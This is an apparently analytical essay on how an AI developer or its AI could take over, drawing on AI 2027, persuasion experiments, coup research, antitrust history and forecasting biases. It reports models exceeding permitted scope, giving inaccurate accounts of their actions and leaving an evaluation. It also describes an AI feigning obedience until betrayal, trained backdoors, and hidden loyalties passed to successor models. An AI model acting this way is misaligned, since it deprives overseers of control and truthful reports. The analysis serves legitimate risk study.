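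### Two votes out of ten

Agent-4 is misaligned in both endings of *AI 2027*, and the committee has the same evidence in each. The committee votes six to four both times, but with opposite results, so two members changing sides is enough to decide who rules the world.

If the vote is to continue, OpenBrain makes quick fixes that remove the warning signs but leave the problem. If the vote is to slow down, it brings in outside researchers, who question isolated copies of Agent-4 about its past work and get contradictory answers, which convince the leadership of the problem. The ending depends on whether people look hard enough, and how soon.

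The scenario reaches this fork only with some luck. Kokotajlo and colleagues think it very plausible that nobody would have caught Agent-4, and then the committee would have had nothing to vote on. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control* (2026), the variant with close competitors, also questions the next step, in which the company discovers the problem and simply switches Agent-4 off.

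### Why income doesn't settle it

An AI that seeks wealth for its own purposes and a developer that seeks wealth through its AI need nearly the same things at first. Both need satisfied customers, more chips and friendly officials. They differ in what they eventually want the money for, which financial accounts don't show.

In the story's race ending, Agent-5 goes on sale after tests show, correctly, that it always refuses malicious requests from bad actors. Customers get what they pay for, tax revenue soars, and new medicines arrive every week. An economist comparing this boom with the one in the slowdown ending would struggle to tell which AI was working for people.

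Suppose an investor thinks there is a 20% chance that a developer's AI is only pretending to obey. If a pretending AI is just as likely as an obedient one to produce record profits, those profits should not change the investor's estimate, even if they continue for another ten years. The people in *AI 2027* overlook this when they trust the AI more with each week that passes without treachery, although an AI waiting for a safe moment to betray them would also behave well during those weeks.

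How often people overrule the AI, and whether anything changes when they do, would be a better sign of who is in charge than formal approval. In the race ending of AI 2027, people still formally approve the AI's major decisions, but by mid-2028 they almost always accept its recommendations. If a developer gives up income because its AI falls short of a safety standard, that is some evidence that people are still in charge.

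### Is obedience the harder assumption?

According to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, many founders of AI companies assumed that they would control superintelligence, and saw the main danger as the wrong people having it. Yudkowsky and Soares think controlling it is the hard part. Developers train an AI by rewarding its behaviour and cannot set its goals directly. An AI with other goals could score just as well as one that shared its developer's goals, if it knew which behaviour earned the reward.

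The usual reply is that developers get many attempts. They can test a model, find faults, retrain it and test it again, and they have a strong commercial reason to do so because few companies will keep paying for an agent that ignores their instructions. In the slowdown ending of AI 2027, OpenBrain eventually succeeds this way, training a series of misaligned models and reading their reasoning until it finds a method that works. But repeated attempts help only with faults that people can see, and they have to happen before the AI is strong enough to prevent the next attempt. OpenBrain nearly runs out of time to make them.

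There are also reasons to think the AI is more likely to obey. Companies already rent AI for large amounts of work, which they would be unlikely to do if it usually ignored instructions. A human-led takeover also requires the AI only to follow its owner's orders, while a good future requires someone to work out what is good for humanity and how to teach it to the AI. The AI Futures Project warns that a ruler with fully loyal superintelligent AIs could ignore the law, the public and even former allies.

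However, current AI has earned its reputation for reliability mostly on work that people can check. In the race ending, people can still read all of Agent-5's code, but they no longer understand it. Reliability on ordinary tasks is weak evidence of how an AI would behave in that situation.

The kind of disobedience that remains also matters. An AI that makes a million important decisions and follows its orders 99.9% of the time still departs from them a thousand times. Unrelated lapses cause accidents and lawsuits, but a takeover would require lapses that serve a common aim, and an AI with such an aim might behave perfectly until the few occasions when disobeying would advance it. It therefore seems reasonable to assume obedience in the early, money-making stage of these scenarios. Assuming it of an AI far more capable than its overseers requires a further argument, which nobody has yet been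 able to test.

### Whether current models stay within their instructions

The clearest recent case is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to add to ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex in October 2026. OpenAI shelved the model in late September after internal tests. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had become better at completing complex tasks but worse at staying within the limits users set.

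Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that OpenAI found two main problems with the model. It sometimes carried on without asking for permission and used outside tools when this could be unsafe, and it gave inaccurate accounts of what it had and had not done. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, adds that the model showed more of what OpenAI calls deceptive behaviour than its predecessor.

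Its predecessor had problems as well. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tested GPT-6 Astra before its release in simulated cybersecurity exercises. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* gives the share of runs in which each model completed an attack that nobody had authorised:

| Model | Runs with an unauthorised simulated attack |
|---|---|
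| GPT-5.5 | 0% (smaller set of tests) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 29.2% |

In some runs, GPT-6 Astra exceeded its permitted scope without misunderstanding it. The model noted in its reasoning that an action was out of scope, then took it anyway on the grounds that it was harmless or not expressly forbidden.

OpenAI's standard safeguards were off in these tests, and the model may have behaved differently because it recognised that it was in a simulation. GPT-5.5's score of zero is also weak evidence that later models got worse, because it was tested on a smaller set of runs. If that set had contained only 20 runs, for example, a model with a true rate of 6.3% would still have scored zero about a quarter of the time. The jump from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra is stronger evidence.

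Outside simulations, OpenAI has said that more than 1,000 of its agents were involved in an incident targeting the AI platform Hugging Face. Digital Trends describes agents that left a cybersecurity evaluation while trying to complete their assignment. That is a serious failure to stay within bounds, but the agents look like they were pursuing an assigned task too aggressively, not gathering money for a plan of their own as Prometheus does. The incident could also fit the early part of a story in which AIs later seek power, since OpenBrain's earlier AIs in *AI 2027* lie to people before any of them systematically plots to gain it.

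Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off behind the Astra decision. OpenAI had reduced "model laziness", the tendency to give up on difficult tasks, but it is hard to make a model persist through obstacles without also making it exceed its instructions. Customers pay for finished work, so developers have a commercial incentive to train the same persistence that weakens control.

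OpenAI gave up a planned product over this, which suggests that its staff still decide what it sells. They could make that decision because their tests caught the problem. If later models' reports of their own actions are less accurate, testers will have to rely on independent records of what the models did.

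## From wealth to political power

A developer with a fortune and an obedient AI still has no legal authority over anyone. Voters can elect a government that dislikes the developer and can tax it, fine it or seize its computers. To take over, the developer has to reach a position from which voters, courts and officials can no longer remove it. It could try to do this by persuading people, making them depend on its services, buying influence or using force. The Omega Team relies on the first three. It doesn't use force itself, but it arranges coups and uprisings that overthrow a few dictators who resist it.

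### Persuasion

The team's news channels spend two years winning the public's trust and then help its favoured parties win one election after another. This works only if AI persuades people better than ordinary campaigners do, the effect lasts until people vote, and nobody else has a similar AI arguing the other side.

There is now good evidence that AI persuades better than people do, at least in writing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a person or an AI trying to change their minds, and then rated the position again. The exchange typically lasted about 14 minutes, and participants were not told whether they were talking to a person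 or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

| Human persuaders | Preparation | Points by which they moved opinion | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 3 hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | Topics a week ahead, plus about 10,000 conversations in a typical career | 6.9 | 5.9 |
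| Elite debaters | 8 hours of paid research on topics they chose | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 16 hours of paid preparation, including practice against the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |

(The AI's lead in the last row comes from a separate comparison, so it is not exactly comparable with the others.)

The AI's advantage came from how much it wrote. It produced 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. Inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones, and participants could hardly tell which persuaders were making things up.

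In the fourth experiment, participants talked to an AI or to a canvasser whose firm had raised money for Save the Children for years, and could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

Most of the effect on opinion wore off. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

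The experiments did not test voting. A two-point shift on an agreement scale does not equal a shift of two per cent of the vote, and someone can change their mind about a policy without changing party. The participants were also paid volunteers who heard only one side, whereas voters hear from several campaigns and from people they know. A campaign would first have to get voters to read long messages from a stranger.

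But AI would remove a shortage of labour. Talking to 10 million voters for 14 minutes each takes 2.3 million hours, or about 1,400 people working full time for a year. An AI could hold all of those conversations in the last week before an election, leaving little time for the effect to fade, and repeat them before the next one.

The results also apply better to a chatbot than to the Omega Team's news channels. A broadcaster cannot answer each viewer's objections with a page of facts, but AI developers already run services that do this for hundreds of millions of people a week. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that if rival campaigns rent the same AI, its supplier can still favor one side by deciding which positions the AI will argue for. Outsiders could test for crude bias by asking the AI the same questions many times. They would find it harder to detect bias that varied with what the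 AI knew about each user.

Nobody has run an experiment on an AI that talks to the same person every day for years. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei expects such an AI to have far more influence over people than social networks have now, and perhaps to be able to brainwash most people. Amodei knows the technology well as Anthropic's chief executive, but this is a prediction about future systems. The follow-up survey gives some reason for doubt, because people quickly drifted back toward their earlier views after one conversation, though it doesn't show whether they would do so if the conversations continued.

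### Dependence

In Tegmark's story, the Humanitarian Alliance spends more than all governments combined, so people get their jobs and services from the team's companies and have little reason to want their governments back.

In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), the Oxford economist Carvalho deliberately explores an unlikely but catastrophic outcome. In the scenario, a government wants to stay ahead of China and badly needs economic growth, so it exempts AI companies from rules on land, energy and data, helps finance them and protects them from spies. Eventually the state and the companies become hard to tell apart. Cheap capital and light regulation then let the companies buy up power suppliers, chipmakers and the firms that build products on their AI. Carvalho calls this an "AI black hole".

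The companies' customers would be in a weak position. A bank that has dismissed its call-centre staff and reorganised itself around one supplier's AI cannot easily refuse a price increase. The supplier could also use this dependence for political ends. It might cut off an organisation it disliked, or quietly give it a worse AI, which the organisation would find hard to prove. Carvalho writes that doing this to a whole country would amount to a national strike.

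Governments could come to depend on the companies for money as well. If AI replaces workers, income tax revenue falls just as more people need benefits. The government then has to raise much more from AI companies, which gain a say in what the government pays for when they negotiate with it. Governments outside the United States would have even less leverage, since an American company can shift its profits to a tax haven by charging its foreign subsidiaries for the use of its intellectual property.

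These threats work only if customers cannot switch to a comparable AI. Carvalho accepts this, and thought cheap, widely available AI had become more likely after the Chinese developer DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. With several developers close in capability in late 2026, a company that cut off a government would probably lose the contract to a rival. AI developers' revenues are also still small compared with government budgets. The US federal government spends about $7 trillion a year, more than 80 times Anthropic's revenue run rate.

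A government that depends on a company for revenue does not always obey it, either. Several oil-producing states relied on foreign oil companies for much of their income and nationalised them in the 1970s. But an oil field stays where it is when the owners leave, whereas a developer could switch off its AI or move it abroad. A powerful government may also back the owners. Iran nationalised its British-run oil industry in 1951, and two years later the United States and Britain backed a coup that removed the prime minister responsible. An American developer might therefore have more power over a small foreign country than over the US government.

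Part of Carvalho's argument does not depend on a monopoly. European elites accepted democracy and paid for schools and welfare partly because they needed workers and feared revolts. If AI and robots could do the work and suppress dissent, elites would need workers less and fear them less. Amodei shares this worry, because he thinks democracy rests on the economy's need for the whole population. This change would make a takeover easier for whoever attempted one, but it would happen gradually, and it applies to owners in general, so it does not explain how one developer would end up above the rest.

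### Buying influence

Prometheus tells the Omega Team which politicians to support and whom to bribe. A real developer could soon afford to do this on a large scale. The campaign-finance group OpenSecrets put the cost of all campaigns for US federal office in 2024 at about $16 billion, slightly less than Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. (Anthropic has already promised most of its money to suppliers.)

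Money is much less useful when voters don't want what it is spent to promote. Michael Bloomberg spent about $1 billion of his own fortune seeking the Democratic nomination for president in 2020 and won only American Samoa. Lobbying over technical rules is a better investment, because few voters follow the details and officials often need companies' expertise. A developer that wanted lighter reporting duties or faster permits for data centres could probably get much of what it asked for.

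The fortunes could become much larger. John D. Rockefeller, the founder of Standard Oil, was worth about 2% of US output at his peak. Amodei calculates that the same share would now be about $600 billion, and that Elon Musk had already passed this with about $700 billion. He can imagine AI companies, chipmakers and perhaps the firms that build on AI together taking in $3 trillion a year and being valued at $30 trillion, with owners worth trillions each. He fears that so few people with so much money could effectively control government policy. He told an interviewer that he was at least somewhat uncomfortable with how much power a few AI companies had gained "almost overnight, almost by accident" (Fortune, 2026).

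But Amodei also describes the government influencing technology companies. He wrote that they were reluctant to criticise the US government, while the government supported extreme opposition to regulating AI. He blames this partly on data centres, which account for a substantial part of US economic growth and so tie the companies' interests to the government's. Companies that stay quiet for fear of offending the president do not control the government, even though they have influence over it.

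The developer could also lose political influence it has bought. The politicians it backs may lose the next election, or win and ask for more in return for their support. To make its influence permanent, the developer would have to change how people win and lose office.

### Force and AI-enabled coups

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a Forethought report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes how a small group might seize political power illegally. It starts from the fact that even dictators need soldiers to follow orders and officials to keep ministries running. A coup can fail when these people refuse. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners sent tanks into Moscow but never got their forces to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days.

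If AI systems did the jobs of soldiers and officials and obeyed only the person at the top, nobody would be left to refuse orders. This route to power is open mainly to people who already command armies and ministries, such as presidents and generals, rather than to companies, which have no armies to automate.

A developer would do better to train hidden loyalties into its AIs, as OpenBrain's executives could have done. AI increasingly helps to build its successors, so a secretly loyal model could pass its loyalty on to them. A government that bought these models to run drones or command systems would unknowingly arm the plotters. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar also consider a group with exclusive access to an AI far ahead of everyone else's. It could have the equivalent of a huge staff of strategists, hackers and weapons designers working on its plan, while its opponents had only people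 and weaker AI.

Some evidence suggests that a developer could hide behaviour in a model. Researchers led by Evan Hubinger at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but to insert weaknesses when it gave 2024 (*Sleeper Agents*, 2024). Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour. A trigger like this is much simpler than a loyalty that would guide an AI through a coup, but the experiment shows that passing ordinary training and tests does not prove that a model has no hidden behaviour.

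Such a coup would also depend on the armed forces giving AI so much control that people could no longer stop it, and buying most of that AI from one developer. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that armed forces use several suppliers and require their AI to obey the law. They also want developers to train AI to refuse to help with a coup, even if the developer's own executives ask, and to let outsiders check models for hidden loyalties. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei adds that a court or legal panel might hold an off switch for autonomous weapons.

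A developer could instead build its own weapons, but it would struggle to do this unnoticed. Amodei's January essay ranks AI companies as less of a danger than the Chinese Communist Party, democracies with advanced AI, and undemocratic countries with large data centres. He writes that companies have the computers, expertise and users, but lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure. Much of what they would need to do would be illegal or at least look very suspicious. He suggests that they publicly promise not to build or stockpile military hardware, not to use their products for propaganda, and not to let individuals use large amounts of computing power without accountability.

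### What a government can do to a company

A government has courts, police and an army. It can imprison a developer's staff, and the developer's most valuable property sits in huge data centres whose addresses are public. The government can also require a licence, break the company up or take it over, and it can act quickly. In April 1952, President Truman seized most of the American steel industry overnight to prevent a strike during the Korean War.

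The steel companies sued, and within eight weeks the Supreme Court ruled that Truman had exceeded his powers. He complied and returned the mills. An AI developer would have the same legal protection, and in a fast scenario, eight weeks of litigation may give it time to move its models or its money.

Amodei's June essay mentions the East India Company and American firms of the late nineteenth century as companies that captured the state or became something like one. The East India Company came closer than any other company to the outcome of a takeover scenario. It began in 1600 as a group of London merchants with a royal monopoly on trade with Asia. In 1757 its troops defeated the ruler of Bengal at Plassey after it made a deal with one of his commanders, and in 1765 it won the right to collect taxes in Bengal and neighbouring provinces. By the early 1800s it had an army of roughly 200,000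 soldiers, most of them Indian.

The East India Company had influence in Parliament but never ruled Britain. Many members of Parliament had owned its shares, and some of its returning officials bought seats. Still, when the company needed a £1.4 million government loan in 1773, Parliament used the occasion to begin supervising it. Parliament tightened its control in 1784, ended most of the company's trading monopoly in 1813 and the rest in 1833, and transferred its territories to the Crown in 1858, after a large rebellion in India.

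This was little comfort to people in Bengal, who paid taxes to a foreign company for 93 years and then to a foreign government. The company's power over them came at least as much from soldiers and local allies as from trading profits, and much of its wealth came from taxes it collected after gaining that power. An AI developer with similar backing from the US government might dominate weaker countries while remaining subject to American law.

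Standard Oil had no army, and the government of the country where it operated could enforce the law against it. Rockefeller founded the company in 1870, and within about ten years it controlled roughly 90% of American oil refining. In 1892 Ohio's highest court ordered the state's Standard Oil company to leave the trust that held the business together, and the owners later regrouped under a company in New Jersey, where the law was more favorable. The federal government sued in 1906, and in 1911 the Supreme Court upheld an order splitting the business into 34 companies. Standard Oil obeyed the order, but competitors had already reduced its market share by then. Rockefeller kept his shares in the successor companies and became richer than before.

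The federal case took four and a half years. If a similar case had begun when Anthropic's run rate was $81 billion, and revenue then grew 1.7-fold a year, as Anthropic's own target implies, its run rate would be about $880 billion by the time of the ruling. At OpenAI's past growth rate of 3.4-fold a year, it would be about $20 trillion. Ordinary antitrust law could cope with the slower growth, but with the faster growth the government would need emergency powers or would have to act before the company had obviously done anything wrong.

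### Governments and developers in 2026

The US government showed in 2026 that it could still limit what a leading developer did. By July it had restricted access to Fable 5, a model from Anthropic, whose run rate was then about $65 billion. Anthropic then released newer models, and its run rate reached $81 billion by the end of October. So the government could restrict a product without much affecting the company's growth.

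The US government had also supported AI companies. Carvalho points to January 2025, when President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI safety and the White House hosted the announcement of Stargate, a $500 billion plan for AI data centres led by OpenAI and other companies. By June 2026, Amodei was welcoming a new executive order as a small step towards a larger role for government. He also asked for further measures, including mandatory outside testing and government power to block the release of dangerous models. He thought early government action was at least a year behind the technology.

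The power Amodei proposes would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control of AI, and automated research that could make these dangers worse. He would limit it to these risks so that officials could not use it to reward friends and punish enemies. The limit is sensible, but like California's disclosure law, the power would not cover an obedient AI that was making its owner dominant. To limit Anthropic's own power, he relies mainly on internal checks such as its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to hold the company to its mission.

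The government's legal powers can restrain the developer only if officials want to use them and can act without the company's AI. In *AI 2027*, officials have these powers throughout but use them to help OpenBrain, because they are more afraid of China than of the company. A government that has moved its analysis, cyberdefence and weapons onto one developer's systems might no longer be able to check the advice it gets, let alone act against the developer.

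### The Windfall Clause

One remedy aims directly at the money. O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019), in *The Windfall Clause*, propose that AI developers promise in advance to give away part of any profits so large that only a fundamental breakthrough could explain them. The rates work like income tax bands, but the bands depend on how large a company's profits are compared with the world economy. They give the example of a company that makes $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion:

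| Profit as a share of world output | Share to give away | Profit in this band | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | $268 billion | $0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $2,412 billion | $24.12 billion |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | $2,320 billion | $464 billion |
| Above 10% | 50% | $0 | $0 |
| Total | | $5,000 billion | $488.12 billion |

The company gives away just under 10% of its profit. In today's world economy of about $120 trillion, it would owe nothing on the first $120 billion of annual profit, and the 20% rate would start at $1.2 trillion, or 1% of world output. The Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford centre that published the full report on the clause, sometimes uses the same 1% as a rough threshold for a windfall, and counts profits before income tax.

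Companies might agree to this because a promise about unlikely profits costs little. O'Keefe and colleagues estimate that for a company with a 1% chance of making such profits from 2060 onwards, the promise would have cost about $650 million in 2019, about 60% more than the most generous corporate donor gave in 2015. (Discounting the payments at the 10% annual rate they use gives about $1 billion, which is still affordable.) The cost rises steeply as the profits become more likely and closer, reaching about $200 billion for a 10% chance that the same payments would start in ten years. The developers most likely to earn a windfall therefore now have the strongest reason not to sign.

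*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) examines whether the clause could also make the race to develop transformative AI safer, because its authors expect existing competition law to be too weak to regulate developers on its own.

O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that having governments tax the profits might be better than relying on the Windfall Clause, but the clause needs only a company's consent, not a political majority, and it can send money to other countries.

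A windfall clause, a developer's promise to share extremely large profits, would be hard to enforce. Its proponents admit that a company could use loopholes or creative accounting, or just break its promise. A developer focused on growth might spend all its income on research and computers and report very little profit for years. If it refuses to pay, someone has to sue. *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*, an online post by a law student, warns that the court might award damages instead of ordering the developer to do what it promised. The post suggests writing the preferred remedy into the contract, or having the developer promise a special class of shares that nobody could buy elsewhere, because courts are more willing to order someone to hand over a thing that money can't replace. Even with these changes, the clause is useful only while the developer still obeys courts.

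The Windfall Clause, a pledge by AI companies to give away part of any extremely large profits, would take effect too late to prevent most of the takeovers in these scenarios. In AI 2027, OpenBrain's revenue exceeds its computing costs by $40 billion in 2027, so it would owe nothing in the year its Agent-5 system wins over Washington. A company could also honor the pledge in full and still dominate the world. If its profits equaled half of world output, it would give away about 22% of world output and keep 28%, slightly more than the United States' current share.

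The donations could even add to the developer's power. In Tegmark's story, the Omega Team replaces governments by giving money away, and donations of $488 billion a year would make recipients very grateful to whoever chose them. O'Keefe and colleagues want the people who distribute the money to be accountable and the public to regard them as legitimate, but they also want developers to be comfortable with the arrangement. They had not yet worked out who should distribute the money.

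## What such stories are worth as evidence

A takeover story with six steps, each 80% likely, has about a 26% chance of coming true in full. With ten such steps, the chance falls to 0.8^10, or about 11%. Both figures assume that the steps are independent, meaning that one happening doesn't change the likelihood of the others.

The steps in takeover scenarios are not independent, though. Suppose AI research has an even chance of being easy to automate. If it is easy, each of the ten steps has a 96% chance of happening, and if it is hard, each has a 64% chance. Every step still has an 80% chance overall, but the chance of all ten rises to about 34%, because the easy case makes them all likely at once. Multiplying the steps' chances gives the right answer only if each one is the chance of that step given that all the earlier ones have happened.

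Even experienced forecasters can misjudge the probability of a multi-step scenario. In August 2015, the forecaster Nate Silver divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages, gave him roughly even odds at each, and multiplied them to get about a 2% chance of success. Trump won the nomination. One result cannot prove a 2% forecast wrong, but a candidate who had survived the first four stages would surely have had better than even odds in the last two.

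A sceptic can also make any story look very unlikely by splitting it into more steps. If a story has twenty steps and each has an 80% chance, the whole story has a chance of about 1%. When someone splits an 80% step in two, each half needs a chance of about 89% to keep the combined chance at 80%, and it is easy to forget to raise the numbers.

### Many routes to one ending

Some details make a story less likely without making its ending less likely. In *AI 2027*, the committee votes six to four. A vote of seven to three would have led to the same ending, so a reader estimating the risk of takeover can ignore the exact count.

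Other steps matter but have substitutes. For example, a developer that cannot pay for chips out of revenue might get the money from investors or a government. Suppose a scenario has ten independent steps, each with an 80% chance of success, which gives the whole chain an 11% chance. If each step also has a backup that works half the time when the first version fails, the chance of each step rises to 90% and the chance of the whole chain rises to 35%.

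When takeover stories are mutually exclusive, the chance that one of them comes true is the sum of their individual chances. Thirty such stories with a 0.5% chance each would make a takeover 15% likely, even though a reader would be right to bet heavily against each one. Yudkowsky and Soares rely on this kind of argument when they say that they cannot predict how events will unfold but know how they will end.

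A takeover could happen in many ways, so the improbability of one scenario doesn't make takeover improbable. There are also many ways for the world to avoid a takeover, but few people write about them. Rivals might keep pace, a court might order a break-up, or the AI might stop improving for some technical reason. The ease of inventing more takeover scenarios therefore doesn't show that takeover is probable.

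### What detail does to judgement

In July 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the chance of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations that year. The two events together cannot be more likely than the suspension alone, because whenever both happen, the suspension happens. Yet the first group's average estimate was 0.14%, and the second group's was 0.47%.

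Students made the same error about disasters. They put the chance of a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people at 2.2%, but the chance of a California earthquake causing such a flood at 3.1%. Adding a motive has a similar effect. Tversky and Kahneman described a man and asked people to rank statements about him by likelihood. Only 23% thought he was more likely to have killed an employee than to be a drug addict, but 50% did when the statement added that he killed the employee to stop him talking to the police.

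In *Conjunction Fallacy*, Yudkowsky warns that adding detail to a prediction about technology can make it seem more plausible while making it less probable. *AI 2027* gives nearly every decision a motive. For example, OpenBrain races because it fears its competitors, and officials protect it because they fear China. These motives may well be realistic, but each one makes the whole scenario less probable because it also has to be true.

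The Istanbul result has a more charitable explanation. Forecasters who read only about the suspension may not have thought of Poland. Those who also read about the invasion learned of a route they would have overlooked, and could reasonably raise their estimate. On this view, the only error was the first group's lack of imagination. Readers can likewise learn from a takeover story about a real danger they had missed. If they do, they should raise their estimate of takeover by any route at least as much as their estimate of takeover by the route in the story.

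The wording of the question matters too. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argued that many such errors disappear when people think in frequencies instead of probabilities, as Collins explains in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*. Tversky and Kahneman's own results partly support him. They asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. About 65% gave the second, narrower group the higher figure. When the question was how many of 100 men fitted each description, only 25% did. A reader of *AI 2027* could similarly imagine 100 futures starting from today, and ask in how many one developer takes over, and in how many it does so in the way the scenario describes.

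Tversky and Kahneman gave a second reason for caution that applies especially well to takeover stories. Successful plans make better stories than failed ones, because success comes from a few likely steps, while failure can come from any of many unlikely accidents. If twenty independent mishaps each have a 5% chance of stopping a developer's plan, the plan fails about 64% of the time, yet a story in which any one of them stopped it would seem contrived.

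### Imagining more futures can make forecasts worse

To counter overconfidence, scenario consultants ask clients to imagine a wider range of futures than usual and write a full story about each. Econlib (2006) describes how the psychologist Philip Tetlock tried this with political experts, who imagined different futures for the Japanese economy and for Canada, which might have broken up. The book *Expert Political Judgment* reports that the experts ended up giving too much probability to too many futures, so the total exceeded 100%. Experts who drew on many ideas were more susceptible to this error than those who relied on one big theory.

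Suppose an expert gives Canada a 10% chance of breaking up, a 60% chance of staying as it is and a 30% chance of becoming more united. After writing a vivid story about each outcome, she changes her estimates to 25%, 55% and 40%. These add up to 120%, so at least one is too high. If she scales them down to total 100%, the chance of a break-up is still 21%, about twice her first estimate, although she has learned nothing new about Canada.

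A later forecasting tournament used scenarios with more discipline. Collins reports in *Better forecasting* that the organisers trained some forecasters in scenario development for less than an hour a year. The forecasters were taught to question their assumptions, identify what drives events and consider the best and worst cases, but also to make the probabilities of all the options add up to 100%. Collins calls this training a rare exception to the generally weak evidence that people can learn to overcome their biases.

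Fiction causes a further problem because people hear only the stories someone wanted to tell. In 2002 Bostrom warned of a "good-story bias". If people's sense of what is realistic is shaped by films and novels, people will underrate dull futures, such as a sudden human extinction that no hero gets a chance to prevent. By the same reasoning, they may underrate a future in which AI companies compete for decades and none wins.

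Yudkowsky argued in 2007 that people should not generalise from fictional evidence. A novelist chooses the events of a plot, so readers cannot infer from them how often such events happen. A century of fictional robot revolts since Čapek's *R.U.R.* therefore provides no data about real robots. Similar plots in several takeover scenarios do not confirm one another either, since their writers read the same books and often each other's drafts.

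### A forecast from 2021

A writer's earlier predictions are better evidence than the plot, because readers can compare them with what happened. Kokotajlo's "What 2026 Looks Like" contained many claims about particular years. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) grades those for 2022 to 2024:

| Grade | Claims about 2022 | Claims about 2023 | Claims about 2024 | All three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
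| Fully correct | 7 | 5 | 7 | 19 |
| Partly correct or unclear | 1 | 4 | 4 | 9 |
| Wrong | 1 | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| Number graded | 9 | 10 | 16 | 35 |

More than half of the essay's predictions were fully correct, which is impressive for something written a year before ChatGPT came out. The share that were fully correct fell from 78% for the first year to 44% for the third, and predictions about technology seemed to do better than those about society. The grader spent about an hour on the scoring and relied mostly on intuition, so a stricter judge might get different numbers.

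Kokotajlo told Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, that he made his predictions by asking what people could do next with the technology they already had. Programs that predict text could become chatbots, chatbots could write notes to themselves while reasoning, and several of them could then work together as agents. He thinks getting the years right was partly luck.

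Kokotajlo also made mistakes on two subjects that takeover scenarios depend on heavily, since the developer needs factories and then political power. He expected new chip factories to end the chip shortage by 2024, but they took longer to build. He also expected partisan AI to split the internet, with American liberals and conservatives using different technology, and that mostly did not happen. He rejects the broader charge that he expects too much change too soon in the physical world. For instance, he had predicted no self-driving cars, and he thinks he slightly underestimated how many people would use AI.

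Kokotajlo's record is also subject to a selection effect, because many people made predictions about AI in 2021 and the ones whose predictions came true became well known. His good record should raise a reader's confidence in him, but by less than if someone had picked him at random before the results were in. He told Collier that *AI 2027* extends fewer years ahead than the earlier essay but may be harder to get right because it contains more technological revolutions, including an intelligence explosion.

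### Grading *AI 2027*

In February 2026 the AI Futures Project compared its scenario with what happened in 2025. It rated the pace of each numerical prediction, where 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast as predicted. The overall pace was about 0.65. At that pace, twelve months of the story would take about eighteen and a half months in reality.

The figure depends on the averaging method. Seven of the fifteen predictions were about computing power and were mostly on schedule, so the group averaged by category to keep them from dominating the result. A plain average of all fifteen gives 75%.

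Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) graded the scenario again in August in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They put the pace at 70 to 90%, with 75% as a single figure. This does not necessarily mean that AI had sped up, because they had also dropped some old predictions, including the programming scores for mid-2025, which had been far behind schedule. By late November, the AI Futures Project had not published a newer grading on its blog.

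These are some of the predictions from the two reviews:

| Prediction | In *AI 2027* | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading developer's run rate, 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading developer valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leader ahead of American rivals, late 2025 | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |
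| Leader ahead of China, mid-2026 | About 6 months | About 7 months |
| Chinese government combines its AI projects | Mid-2026 | No sign of it by August 2026 |

The prediction about American rivals is the most direct test of whether one developer is pulling away, and it failed. The AI Futures Project classes it as qualitative, so its failure does not lower the 65% or the 75%. Someone who reads only the headline figure could easily think the whole story is happening a little late.

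A single measure of pace suits some predictions much better than others. It works for revenue, which can reach a predicted level six months late, but it can't describe the difference between a race with one leader and a race between several equal companies. The group's method allows for this, because the group first checks whether events are roughly on track or heading in a different direction. In August, Kokotajlo still thought they were on track.

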